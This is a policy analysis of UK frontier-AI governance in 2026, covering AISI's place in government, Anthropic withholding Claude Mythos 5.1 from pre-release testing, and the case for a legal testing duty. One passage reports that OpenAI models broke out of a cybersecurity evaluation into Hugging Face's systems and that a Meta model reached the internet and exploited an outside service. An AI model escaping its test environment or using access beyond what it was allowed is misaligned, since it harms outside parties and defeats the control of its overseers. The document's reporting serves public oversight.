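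Burnham divided DSIT's work among three departments. Science and innovation went to Reynolds, who returned as secretary of state for business, innovation, science and trade. Digital policy went back to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work, took over AI strategy and AISI, and Burnham announced a new AI Taskforce, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’*. The new AI minister, who works from the Cabinet Office, provided some continuity, having served in DSIT since September 2025, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

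The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, which may increase its influence. It also showed that Kyle's plan to protect the institute from politics had achieved little. AISI had changed its name under one prime minister and its department under the next, and Parliament had still not passed an Act to establish it in law.

Any new frontier AI bill would presumably start in the Cabinet Office, but in late 2026 the government was not promising one. Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that countries must agree that humans will always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that on 6 December Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, partly because he feared that Britain would then lose access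 to foreign technology. He was speaking on *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, the BBC programme on which Kyle had promised in February 2024 to make companies hand over their test data.

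## The 2026 dispute over access to new models, and the arguments for and against a legal duty

Voluntary testing still seemed to be working in July 2026. Kanishka Narayan, soon to be Burnham's AI minister, told MPs on 8 July that developers including Google DeepMind were giving AISI recent models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. He also said legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. Eight weeks later, Anthropic released its most powerful model without giving it to AISI.

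### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic designed Claude Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and lets only approved organisations use it. An earlier Mythos had led to crisis meetings of finance ministers and central bankers, who feared that attackers could use it against the financial system. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the new version was "only available to a set of US organisations" when Anthropic released it on 1 September. The company said it was working with the American government to widen access. AISI did test Astra, a new model that OpenAI released the same week and rated "critical" for cyber capability.

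The Financial Times, which broke the story, called it the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That claim seems to conflict with earlier cases. Anthropic had reportedly released Claude 3 in 2024 without leaving time for British tests, and Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release in 2025. Anthropic's motive does seem to have been new. In 2024 it had blamed practical difficulties, but this time comparable American organisations received the model and British testers did not. Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials thought it was aligning itself with the Trump administration and feared that other American companies would follow.

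They had some reason to worry. Over the summer the administration had banned exports of the previous generation of the model because the Commerce Department feared that users could get around the model's safeguards. The administration then lifted the ban. In July a Commons committee warned that foreign powers could cut British scientists off from AI and other key technologies "at a whim" (Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026)).

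On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested Astra, but the official's claim could still be true if American officials had finished testing it first.

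In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Stan names only one model that Anthropic had held back, Mythos 5.1, so the second refusal is doubtful.

The White House had asked only to test models first. But developers usually want to release a finished model quickly, and AISI needs a week or two for even its lightest round of tests. If American testing runs until shortly before the release date, Britain loses pre-release access even if no one has refused it.

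The dispute eased within three weeks. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of advanced AI models", following work with developers and the US government. The statement does not specify whether Mythos 5.1 was one of those models, or whether AISI had received any of them before release. It also suggests that Britain needed agreement from both the companies and Washington. The arrangement was still voluntary, so neither the companies nor the US government had to cooperate on the next model.

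### Mythos 5.1 under Kyle's pledge

Kyle's February 2024 pledge covered notice before training, supervised testing and the test data, but he never settled which companies would have to comply. Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain, so a law covering only models on the British market would not have applied to it. Including any company with a British office would have brought in Anthropic, which has one in London. That law would have been much more ambitious, since Britain would have been demanding documents about a product nobody in the country could buy.

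If the law had applied, a duty to share results would have given officials Anthropic's own measurements of how well the model attacks computer systems and how much it helps with dangerous biology. These would have been useful even if the model had no British customers, because thieves can steal a model, approved users can misuse it, and competitors often match it within months. The notice before training might have been even more useful, because the government would have known that a stronger Mythos was coming and could have started negotiating for access long before September.

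If there had been a legal duty to give access, AISI could have checked Anthropic's measurements by running its private cyber challenges on Mythos 5.1 and comparing the scores with Astra's. It could also have attacked the safeguards.

Neither duty would have let British banks, hospitals or security firms use Mythos 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in their own systems, because a testing law cannot make a company sell its product. American organisations got that head start, and missing it may well have been the greater loss to Britain.

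A legal duty would have had some force against the White House's request, because a company can more easily turn down one government's request if another government's law requires it to act. The two demands were also compatible, since British law could have let American officials test first as long as AISI tested the model before any British release. But Washington could have replaced the request with an export ban, as it had already done with the previous generation of Mythos. An American company facing both an American ban and a British duty would almost certainly obey the ban, and it could probably avoid breaking British law by not releasing the model in Britain.

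A duty to send results would have been more likely to succeed than a duty to give access, because a written report reveals less than the model does. The US government might still have objected to a report that described new methods of attack in detail.

### The case for a law

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, makes the fullest case for legislation. The committee scrutinises Reynolds's department. Labour MPs hold seven of its eleven seats, including that of the chair, Liam Byrne, so ministers could not easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack.

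The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but pointed out that it depends on goodwill. It argued that as long as developers cooperate by choice, Britain cannot be sure of testing new models before their release or of hearing about incidents, and nothing ensures a response if AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. AISI had been in roughly that position with a Claude model in 2024.

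The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee listed the lack of any legal power to access models separately from the absence of safety evidence before release, whereas Kyle had combined the two. The independent oversight in Kyle's pledge corresponds to a third gap, the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims.

The committee also criticised gaps that go well beyond his pledge: the lack of a power to stop a release, of compulsory incident reporting, and of adequate controls on what developers do with a model before release. Two incidents that summer had made the last gap look urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August Meta reported that a mistake in setting up a test had let one of its models reach the internet and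 exploit a flaw in an outside service. Both incidents happened during testing, so a law that took effect only at release could not have prevented them. Kyle's duty to give notice before training would have alerted officials that such models were coming, but would not have required developers to report the escapes.

The committee had also heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said on 13 October that they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded the same day. Byrne said afterwards that companies must not have "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

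The committee replied to the old objection that rules hold back growth by arguing that people and businesses will not adopt AI unless they trust it. It calculated from OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. But that figure is for AI's possible effect on productivity in general, and is not evidence that a frontier AI law would produce any particular share of it.

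In a speech in early December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, unexpectedly called for testing before release to become the norm, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*. A minister could agree with her and still oppose legislation, because a norm need not be a law. However, the events of September suggest that a norm without a law can stop being followed as soon as the White House asks for something else.

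### The government's case against acting alone

Burnham's ministers initially left open the possibility of a law. Narayan wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

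On 30 November, Burnham called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", that would cover human oversight of AI, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue it. He indicated that a British bill should wait until countries had agreed on principles.

There is a sound argument for this, because the most dangerous models come from the United States and China, and an agreement that included both would do far more for British safety than any Act of Parliament. The committee accepts much of this argument. Its report describes most advanced models as coming from firms outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach", and it too wants an international convention in 2027. But it also wants domestic law, and it is not obvious why one has to wait for the other. Britain might find it easier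 to persuade other countries to make disclosure compulsory if it had already done so itself.

On 6 December, Reynolds went further than Burnham, telling the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued that no single country could pass a law making independent tests compulsory before release, and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried. He thought that having rules but no companies to regulate would be as bad as having all the companies and no rules. The Guardian reported that officials also feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if the government created a regulator.

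Reynolds seems to have been thinking mainly of access for British businesses and public services, which would suffer if developers stopped offering them the best models, while the officials were thinking of access for AISI's testers. The officials' fear is more specific, since companies may well be franker with a research body that cannot punish them. Parliament could reduce that problem by giving enforcement to a separate regulator and leaving the science to AISI, although companies might still be guarded if AISI had to pass on what it learned.

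Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is right as a matter of law, but whether developers would accept the terms depends on how much complying would cost them compared with what they earn from British customers.

The Mythos 5.1 case weakens the government's argument, because AISI lost access to that model in September even though Britain had passed no law. Ministers had avoided regulation partly to stay on good terms with Washington and the developers. A minister could reply that good relations helped restore access in October, and that Britain might have waited much longer if it had a hostile regulator. That is possible, but it would mean that British testing depends on American goodwill.

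On 19 October, only weeks before Reynolds spoke, the government had also sought some powers over AI companies by tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a separate law about protecting essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen, with the details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation. Smith (2026) interprets it far more broadly in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saying that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and punish those that refused.

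Even on Smith's reading, this would not have fulfilled Kyle's pledge. The power would apply to a developer through its customers, for example because an energy company relied on the developer's model, so it would probably not cover a new model that nobody in Britain was using yet. But if she is even roughly right, the government did not really believe that British law could not be applied to foreign developers.

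### Whether Europe and California prove Reynolds wrong

The European Union and California have both passed laws on frontier AI, but neither law is quite what Reynolds was arguing against.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can comply. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office its safety framework and, by the time it puts a model on the European market, a report on that model. The report must cover the risks the company looked for, how it tested for them, what it found, and why it considers the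 model safe enough to release.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the duties in the EU AI Act apply whether or not a company signs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The duties have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, including the power to demand access to a model and to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

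California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They send much less directly to officials. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. SB 53 does not give the state access to models. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is small for companies of this size.

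It is difficult to tell how well companies are meeting either set of duties, because the reports to the AI Office and to California's emergency office are largely confidential. California does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027. But the big developers have not left Europe or California over these laws.

The European law is close to the duty Kyle promised in February 2024. It obliges companies to test their models and give officials an account of the results, though it does not demand "all of the test data". So Reynolds was wrong if he meant that only a worldwide agreement could impose such duties. He could fairly answer that Britain has less leverage than the EU or California. The EU's market is several times larger than Britain's, and many of the leading developers are based in California and cannot easily leave.

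Some evidence also suggests that regulation delays access. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation for the British delays, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or ordinary business decisions must explain them. If Britain is a fair comparison, the EU's stricter rules account for at most the difference of four percentage points, and the AI Act is only one of those rules. Delays on that scale are a real drawback, but they fall far short of the loss of access that Reynolds warned about.

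Europe's experience also shows the limits of a legal duty. The EU's binding law left it no better placed than Britain to obtain Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations. The law applies to models that developers put on the European market, and Anthropic had not put Mythos 5.1 there. In September the company gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5 instead.

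Reynolds's warning is a much stronger argument against compulsory independent testing than against a duty to share results. Compulsory testing could delay a release by weeks and would require developers to hand their models to a foreign government. But most of the leading developers have already agreed to write a safety report for the EU on each major model they release in Europe. Sending a copy to the UK government would take them very little work, and they are unlikely to give up their British customers to avoid it.
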